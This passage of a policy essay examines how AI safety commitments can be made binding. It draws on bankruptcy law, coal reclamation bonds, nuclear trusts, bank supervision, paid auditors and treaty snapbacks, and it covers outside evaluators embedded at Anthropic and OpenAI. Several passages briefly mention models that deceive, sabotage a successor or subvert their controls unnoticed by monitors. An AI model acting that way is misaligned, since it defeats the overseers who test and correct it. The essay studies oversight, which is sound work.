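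The U.S. Code's *Administrative Powers* subchapter makes an exception for government bodies, which may go on enforcing their police and regulatory powers against a bankrupt company but may not collect a money judgment. The same exception covers organizations acting under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress would presumably need to add an international AI inspectorate. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* explains that courts ask whether an agency is protecting public health and safety or its own financial interest. So California's attorney general could probably still seek an order to stop a bankrupt developer from releasing a dangerous model, but would have to wait with the other creditors to collect any fine. The exception doesn't cover a charity or rival company that has a contract for a pause.

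If a company agreed that its model weights would pass to a government laboratory if it went bankrupt, that clause would probably be unenforceable. Cooley's *Are “Termination On Bankruptcy” Contract Clauses Enforceable?* (2007) explains that once a bankruptcy case begins, courts will not enforce a term that ends a contract because the company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Nor will they enforce a term that forfeits the company's property on those grounds.

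Congress exempted some financial contracts from these rules, but the exemptions are narrow. In Louisiana Pellets, which plenertz (2016) describes for Harvard Law School's Bankruptcy Roundtable, a contract allowed one side to terminate if the other went bankrupt and also breached the contract. The terminating side argued that both had happened. The court held that the extra condition, presumably added to make the clause fairer, took the clause outside the exemption, so the stay applied.

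The asset is much safer if it leaves the company well before the trouble starts. A bankrupt company's estate, the pool of property available to its creditors, includes all its legal and equitable interests. But if the company holds only the legal title to something that belongs to someone else, as a trustee does, the other person's interest is not part of the estate. In *Lauren Helbling vs. Millard P. Thomas, et al* (2013), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio, a man claimed that his son and daughter held a property in trust for him. The court would not rule for the bankruptcy trustee based on legal title alone.

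Courts disagree about whether trust property enters the estate. According to Wright, Constable & Skeen's *Trust Funds and Property of the Debtor's Estate in Bankruptcy*, some judges think it does, but only to the extent of the company's bare title. Either way, the estate gets no greater rights than the company had. If the company's only right to its escrowed cash was to get it back after keeping its promise, its creditors should inherit only that conditional right.

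Escrow can still fail in bankruptcy if the company kept the power to withdraw the money, because a court may then treat the money as the company's own. A bankruptcy trustee can also often reverse payments or pledges that the company made to a creditor for an existing debt in the 90 days before it filed, so a bond posted only when trouble is visible may come too late. A letter of credit avoids much of this risk because the bank pays with its own money.

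Model weights raise further questions in bankruptcy. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* calls the meeting of AI and bankruptcy law "largely uncharted". The first prominent failure was the parent of Builder.ai, a software company rather than a frontier developer. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that it can be hard even to tell what is in the estate, because a company may have combined its own code and data with licensed components and rented infrastructure. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) note that a company that adapts a model often keeps control of the adapted version in bankruptcy.

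A frontier developer would presumably own the weights of a model it trained. If it went bankrupt, the weights would become part of the estate, and whoever ran the bankruptcy would be under pressure to sell them for the highest price. The developer's voluntary safety policy would not ordinarily bind the buyer. Baker Donelson lists issues including licenses, data privacy and valuation, which concern what a model is worth and who may lawfully receive it. It does not list whether a buyer can keep a dangerous model secure.

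A license may offer some protection. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code allows licensees of intellectual property to keep many of their rights when the owner goes bankrupt, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A government laboratory with a paid license to hold and test a model would therefore be in a stronger position than one that relied on the developer's promise of access.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

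Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to give a financial guarantee in case they don't. But it lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, a company must have a history of solvency and pass one of several tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its net worth. Regulators approved the system in 1983, reasoning that some companies were financially sound and unlikely to go bankrupt.

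Three of the largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy within nine months. Public Citizen's *Alpha, Arch, Peabody Energy* (2016) dates the filings to August 2015, January 2016 and April 2016. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* reports that bankrupt companies held $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion in self-bonds nationwide.

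In 2015, Wyoming decided that Alpha Natural Resources no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace $411 million in self-bonds. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. By law, it should then have stopped mining and restored the land. But if it stopped mining, it would have no income to pay for restoration, so the state let it continue without a valid guarantee. In return, Wyoming got a priority claim of $61 million if Alpha liquidated, about 15% of what Alpha had promised.

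Peabody Energy was in a similar position, with more than $1 billion in self-bonds. Inside Energy (2016) reported that the company told the bankruptcy court it would have to close its mines if it had to secure the full amount. Three states settled for priority claims on a pool of $200 million. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Court Approves Clean-Up Deals, Executive Bonuses for Peabody* (2016), Wyoming's share was $127 million, while Peabody had promised more than $700 million of clean-up there. The court approved these agreements along with a bonus plan for Peabody's executives.

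The companies eventually replaced their self-bonds or were on course to. Alpha did so about 17 months after Wyoming's order. Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy court approves Alpha Natural Resources bankruptcy plan, ends self-bonding* reports that the Interior Department had threatened to block the transfer of federal mining leases unless Alpha replaced its self-bonds. Peabody bought about $1.26 billion in commercial surety bonds and joined Indiana's bond pool, according to the law firm Jones Day (2017). The case therefore shows how risky the guarantee was more than it shows a failure to pay. The states were lucky that all three companies survived bankruptcy as going concerns. The Interior Department's threat worked because it controlled leases that the reorganized company could not do without. A government that controlled an AI company's license to operate, or its supply of chips,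 might have the same leverage.

Guarantees from outsiders have a better but imperfect record. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees of all kinds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and regulators had not yet determined whether it would be enough in the rest. Some bonds were too small because the operator had departed from its mining plan or polluted water in a way nobody had foreseen when setting the amount. An AI safety bond would be at least as exposed to surprises. Surety companies now back 76% of coal guarantees, and IEEFA's *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs runs deep* points out that they might struggle in a sharper downturn.

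Federal land managers stopped accepting self-bonds for metal mines in 2001, after similar bankruptcies. The coal regulator advised states in 2016 to accept no new self-bonds, but withdrew the advice after a presidential order on reducing burdens on energy production. Coal companies still had about $1.2 billion in self-bonds in 2017. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal mines.

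### Reactors and oil wells

Owners of American nuclear reactors have to show, while a plant is still earning money, that they will be able to pay for dismantling it. They keep much of the money in external trusts. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026), trusts for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, an average of nearly $900 million each, and trusts for 23 closed reactors held about $11.5 billion. The commission's staff found no shortfalls.

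These figures are due in large part to the rules on topping up the funds. Owners must adjust the required amount every year for the cost of labor, energy and waste burial. They report on their funds every two years, or every year once a reactor is within five years of closing, and must correct any shortfall by the next report. Rising share prices have also helped. Callan (2025), an investment consultancy, found that they were the main reason the funds covered almost 100% of estimated costs in 2024, up from 82.5% in 2022. A long slump could reverse that. The money is also useful only if someone makes sure it is spent on dismantling, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* recommended closer monitoring of how owners spend it.

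Nuclear owners have decades to save, and they can estimate roughly when each plant will close and what closing it will cost. An AI company promising to pause at a dangerous capability has none of these advantages. It could still pay a share of its revenue into a trust each year, so that the fund grew with the business. But if its models reached the threshold within a year or two, the trust would not have had time to grow large.

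Canada's Supreme Court took another approach, putting clean-up duties ahead of creditors after a company had failed. Redwater, a small oil and gas company in Alberta, went bankrupt in 2015. It had 84 wells, most of them inactive, and owed its bank C$5.1 million, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *Bankrupt oil firms must clean up inactive wells, Supreme Court rules*. Its bankruptcy trustee wanted to sell the productive wells to pay creditors and disown the rest, and two lower courts allowed this. While their rulings stood, trustees and receivers in 28 insolvencies disowned more than 10,000 sites, with liabilities of almost C$335 million, according to Alberta Energy Regulator's *Redwater Decision*. The number of wells in the care of the industry's Orphan Well Association rose from 768 to 3,100.

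In *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed those rulings by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that restoring the land was a duty to the public and neighboring landowners, not a debt, so it did not have to be ranked with the creditors' claims. The proceeds from Redwater's assets had to go to clean-up first. The two dissenting judges thought federal bankruptcy law let the trustee abandon the useless sites.

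The ruling also changes behavior before a company goes bankrupt. Lenders now have to consider a company's clean-up duties when they decide whether to lend and on what terms, as Torys advised in *SCC says orphan wells cannot be ignored* (2019). A company with neglected wells will pay more to borrow. A legislature could do something similar for AI by ranking the cost of securing or shutting down a dangerous model ahead of its developer's debts. Banks would then have a reason to ask about safety before they financed a data center.

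Priority does not help, however, if a company has no money left. Dyer and Ragan (2019) compared the C$900 million in security that Alberta held for its oil sands with the cost of cleaning them up, which the province's regulator put at C$27 billion officially and C$100 billion in internal documents. The security would cover between 1% and 3% of that cost. The rest would have to come from whatever the companies still owned when they failed, or from taxpayers.

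## The view that outsiders should judge and watch

Every bond, trust and escrow agreement needs someone to decide whether the company has broken its promise. In the roofer's case, better inspection raised the chance of forfeiture from 0.4 to 0.9 and cut the necessary bond by more than half. Some people therefore focus first on who inspects, because they think a promise holds better when someone other than the company that made it decides whether the trigger has occurred.

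Their main reason is that whoever has to recognize that a commitment has been triggered comes under pressure, as Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic. An evaluator with no stake in the launch gains nothing from a lenient finding, so its findings should not become more lenient as G, the gain from breaking the promise, rises. An outside finding also makes a breach easier to prove, which raises p.

Rivals would benefit from the evidence too. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, and being 80% sure of each of four rivals leaves it only 41% sure of all four. If evaluators inside those companies raised each figure to 95%, Anthropic would be 81% sure of all four and would find it harder to claim that it lacked the evidence.

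### Seeing, judging and acting

Outsiders can hold three different powers over a promise. Seeing means having access to the tests, records and people that show whether the trigger has occurred. Judging means making the finding that counts under the promise. Acting means imposing a consequence, such as blocking a model or seizing a deposit. The roofer's surveyor sees the damage and judges it, and the court acts. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could judge whether AGI had arrived, but only the two companies could enforce the result. (Inspection between states divides the same powers, with the added difficulty that no court stands behind the inspectors.)

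AI companies have recently let outsiders see much more than before. They have mostly kept judging and acting for themselves.

### Working inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually got the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point is too late. A model that a company uses internally could sabotage its successor long before either is released. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model. Apollo thinks testing just before release could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

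In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also says that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, adds METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and says the company is also working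 with SecureBio and talking to several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

METR's staff had started their work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

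Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that evidence had been removed and how much its findings depended on it. Readers therefore get METR's honest verdict, but have to take its word for most of the evidence behind it.

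### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

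On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors. Apollo has six people there for four months to study whether training rewards models for subverting their controls and whether monitors would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

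Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. It approves the individual staff members, decides on their requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

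Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

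Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right. The restriction on internal models probably matters most. A model that speeds up AI research will likely be used inside the company well before its release, so the evidence that a trigger has occurred may concern a model that Transluce cannot publicly discuss.

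OpenAI could let a short agreement lapse instead of dismissing an awkward assessor. Transluce hopes to return early in 2027 with broader access, but the two sides have yet to agree on the conditions, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic describes its own commitment as ongoing, but it made it unilaterally and could withdraw it the same way.

### A trigger that two readers see differently

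Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated research if the rate of AI progress doubles, and METR's work at the company has already led to a disagreement about that trigger. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

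In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to be behind us (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

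So outsiders saw the evidence and reached a judgment, but Anthropic's judgment was the one that counted. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is.

That decision would still have been hard if METR had made it. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main benchmark index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so whoever appoints an outside judge also has to decide who has the burden of proof. A rule that requires action unless the company can show the speedup is below 2 would apply to these figures, but a rule that requires action only once somebody has shown it is above 2 would not.

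The automated research threshold also helps determine when outsiders must review Anthropic's risk reports. Section 3.6 of the policy requires a full external review only if a report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold, and is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not assess its conclusions. As long as Anthropic finds that it has not crossed the threshold, it can treat outside review as optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial safeguard, since it can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

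The rules for a review are fairly strong once it begins. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be close relatives or partners of its staff. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and can criticize Anthropic's reasoning, redactions and conduct. But Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after it goes to the board, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and made their decision. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board begins.

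Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum, and the results show that outside review is useful but can come too late. METR (2026) examined the February report's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It published its review in May, about three months after that release, so the review could improve the report but not delay the model.

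An outside judge who can rule only on a trigger's current wording also has little protection against the company rewriting it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's August report said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a frontier company to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects one to take precautions against an obvious danger that its rules miss, so he does not see the discretion as purely self-serving.

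### Auditors by New Year

The White House Accord of September set no dates for its auditors, but the six companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

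The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they might use, which will be the companies' own. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a brief review of a few documents.

Grading audits by the confidence they can support is one way to distinguish a brief review from a serious audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, they verify continuously and plan for the possibility that the company is deceiving them. This level might be enough to support a treaty between states. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a complementary approach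 in which a company makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to describe its work at OpenAI.

Levels like these would help a customer or legislator interpret an auditor's report, and an Accord that named a level would be much harder to satisfy with a token contract. But the levels would not give the auditor any power to act, and Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

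| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Whose finding counts | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, private reports and staff | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI's | OpenAI, including a board committee |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company gives its auditor | The company's | The company, including a board committee |
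| Bank supervision | Almost everything | The supervisor's | The supervisor |

### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei's precedent, bank supervision, is the only arrangement in the table that gives outsiders all three powers. Supervisors can demand a bank's records, give it ratings with legal consequences, and order it to change. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 while under this supervision.

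In its review of the failure, published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. But they had identified many problems, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks. In August 2022 supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, to make the bank repair its risk management. They had not delivered it when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

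When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk in 2022, it also changed how it measured that risk. It adopted new assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money with it, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. A supervisor who intervenes early has to defend a costly order against a bank that still looks healthy, while one who waits may get lucky. An AI regulator would face stronger pressure, because a frontier company looks healthiest just when its models are most capable.

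### Rules that force the supervisor's hand

In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, and their losses grew. To limit such delays, Congress passed a law in 1991 that introduced prompt corrective action, which ties required steps to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

| Bank's condition | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
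| Significantly undercapitalized | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers, and limits on executives' bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalized | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless regulators document why another course would be better |

The government in Kydland and Prescott's example built the levees because it could still change its decision once the houses were up. Prompt corrective action takes away some of that freedom by requiring regulators to justify any delay, whereas the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had to make a case for acting.

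The rule did not help Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as well capitalized until the run. The market value of its bonds had fallen by an amount close to its entire equity, but accounting rules let it leave most of that loss out of its regulatory capital. GAO had reported a similar problem in 2011. Every bank that had come under these rules for low capital since 2008 and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. A mandatory response can't begin until the measurement that triggers it shows a problem, and capital tends to fall late, after the bad loans or investments are already on the books.

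An AI version could begin with a milder duty at a lower threshold. A law might require a company to give evaluators broader access once its progress reached 1.5 times its old rate, and to slow down once it reached twice the old rate. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic would have triggered the broader access, while the argument about the slowdown continued. People could still dispute the figures, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its methods. Companies would also have a reason to tune the benchmark, as Silicon Valley Bank tuned its model. An outsider would therefore need to choose the measure and change it when it stopped working.

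### Who pays the auditor

Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for auditing its books. An auditor that depends on a client has a reason to judge it leniently, and competition between auditors can make this worse if the client chooses which one to hire.

Anthropic pays Accenture, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI developer. METR avoids the direct conflict by refusing payment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few organizations could work unpaid for every frontier company, year after year. OpenAI's *Our first phase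 of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which give some protection against personal conflicts of interest.

The usual reply to the worry about paid auditors is that a company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, setting the fee or controlling the report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested part of this reply at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit whatever the true level. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report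 falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that how an auditor is hired and paid can change what the auditor reports. The method would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but evaluators of a frontier model may disagree in good faith about what a test means, and few people are qualified to recheck it. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, so the plants had a reason to care about accurate readings.

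Pooled fees are not enough if companies can choose between pools. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, and it also supervised AIG as a group. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. An AI evaluator would need a fixed assignment for several years, and someone other than the company would have to decide when that assignment ends. It would also help to require publication of the evaluator's judgment on whether the trigger had occurred, and to let the company delay publication only briefly, for urgent repairs.

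### When the company is racing or failing

In a race, the company has more to lose by giving outsiders the same access. Anthropic justified its redactions by pointing to other developers, and its secrets become more valuable as AI speeds up research and rivals catch up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms that the company kept its power to require redactions when it widened METR's access. So even if the terms stay the same, the public may learn least about the evidence just as the trigger approaches.

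Faster progress also makes the evaluators' work harder. If progress is twice as fast as before, the field advances as much during a 30-day review as it used to in two months, and as much during Apollo's four months at OpenAI as it used to in eight. The staff who could answer the evaluators' questions are also the ones the company most wants working on its next model.

A failing company has different reasons to cut access. It may dismiss the employees who support the evaluators, move models to a cheaper data center, or sell itself to a buyer who never agreed to have evaluators. An evaluator that depends on the company for devices, office space and free computing would lose these at the same time. A bank cannot shut out its supervisors, because their access comes from statute. Amodei has since made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation, which would give them statutory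 access too.

Without a statute, a company could still arrange in advance to lose money if it cuts off outside evaluators. It could pay several years of their expenses into a trust, and leave a deposit with an escrow agent who must hand it over unless the evaluators certify each quarter that they still have the access they were promised. A company that shut them out would then lose the deposit without anyone having to prove what it was hiding, though it might still do so if it expected to gain enough.

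## The view that treaties can be built to survive a change of power

If a powerful state shuts out treaty inspectors, only other states can hold it to account, whereas a company that shuts out its evaluators is still subject to some country's courts. Those other states may not dare to punish a state that has grown stronger since it signed. Some diplomats and researchers think treaties can reduce this danger if the parties agree on the response to a breach when they sign, so that enforcement depends less on how united or brave they are later.

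### Spreading the plants among countries

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for it. A panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, wrote most of the text. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member.

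The panel wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The panel rejected the obvious alternative, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check their reactors and factories. Under that scheme, a country could do much of the work for a bomb in the name of peaceful research, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions.

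A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the panel proposed spreading them across countries. A seizure would then be an unmistakable warning to other countries, which would have similar plants within reach. If the Authority ran 40 plants, all in one country, that country could seize them all and leave its rivals with none. If four blocs had 10 each, a bloc that seized its own plants would gain only a head start until the others responded. In the formula for keeping a promise, pL + V ≥ G, spreading out the plants mainly lowers G, the gain from a breach. This can work even if nobody imposes a penalty, because the other countries only have to protect themselves.

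The balance helps only if converting a seized plant to weapons production takes long enough for other countries to react. It also depends on no country starting with a secret or unmatched advantage. In 1946 the United States had the only bombs, the only factories for making them, and most of the know-how, and the report left open when it would hand these over. To create the balance, Americans would have had to help put plants in the Soviet Union.

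### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch proposed an Authority much like the panel's, but added swift and certain punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but under the Baruch Plan none of them could have used the veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement.

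This looks like a way to raise p, the chance that a violator pays a penalty. Acheson thought the clause added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war with or without a veto. He also expected it to put off the Soviet Union, and it did. The United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet government would have been letting its rivals decide when it deserved punishment.

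The Soviet Union also objected to the order of events. It would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and surveys while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, and keeping the veto. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

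Stalin's bomb project was already under way in 1946, so different wording on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. But a state that expects to be stronger in three years has good reason to refuse a rule that would hold it to its present position.

### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work, and in return the Security Council agreed to lift sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The deal included a way around the veto that Russia and China could accept.

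Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore contained a snapback, a rule under which the old sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council votes to continue the relief. If a participant in the deal reports significant non-performance, the Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member can then bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no other member can veto their return.

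The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and almost everyone ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. The snapback was automatic, but it could take effect only if states agreed on who was entitled to trigger it.

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, so they had a stronger claim. In August 2025 they accused Iran of violations, including a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025). Iran had been dropping its commitments in stages since the American exit in 2018. The three countries had to act before 18 October 2025, when the snapback was due to expire. They offered to extend it if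 Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to international inspectors, and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes their complaint that Iran "did not engage seriously" with the offer. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good and workable proposals of its own.

The 30 days began on 28 August. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief, and only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to do so. A week later Russia and China sought a six-month delay. RFE/RL (2025) reported that the same four countries supported it, while nine voted against and two abstained. Nine votes are normally just enough to pass a Council resolution, but if those nine countries had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

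The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025). In a statement quoted by Rudaw, the US State Department listed six restored resolutions, the oldest from 2006. Iran's president called the move "unfair, unjust and illegal". According to RFE/RL, Russia's deputy ambassador denied that any snapback had happened or ever would, and called attempts to revive the old resolutions legally void. On 18 October, Russia, China and Iran jointly told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Europeans had never validly used it.

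The European Union restored its own sanctions within days. But UN sanctions are overseen by a Security Council committee that works by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct it. China also buys most of the oil Iran exports. The snapback had raised the chance of a penalty in law to nearly 100%, but the size of the penalty, L, still depended on countries that had opposed the snapback.

Sanctions also gave Iran a reason to abandon its remaining duties, since it had reserved the right in the 2015 deal to stop performing them if sanctions returned. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran moved to suspend a new inspections agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency only weeks after making it. Iran ended that agreement in November, after the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. A snapback is therefore useful mainly as a threat, because states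 have little left to threaten with once they have used it. By the time the Europeans used it, Iran already had the stockpile.

### What happened when Europe reversed its default

Countries that use the euro promise to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national output. Germany was the leading advocate of strict rules in the 1990s. Under the original rules, the European Commission could recommend steps toward a fine, but ministers from the member countries had to vote for them. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and the Commission wanted to move them closer to a fine. The ministers did not give this enough votes and put both cases on hold.

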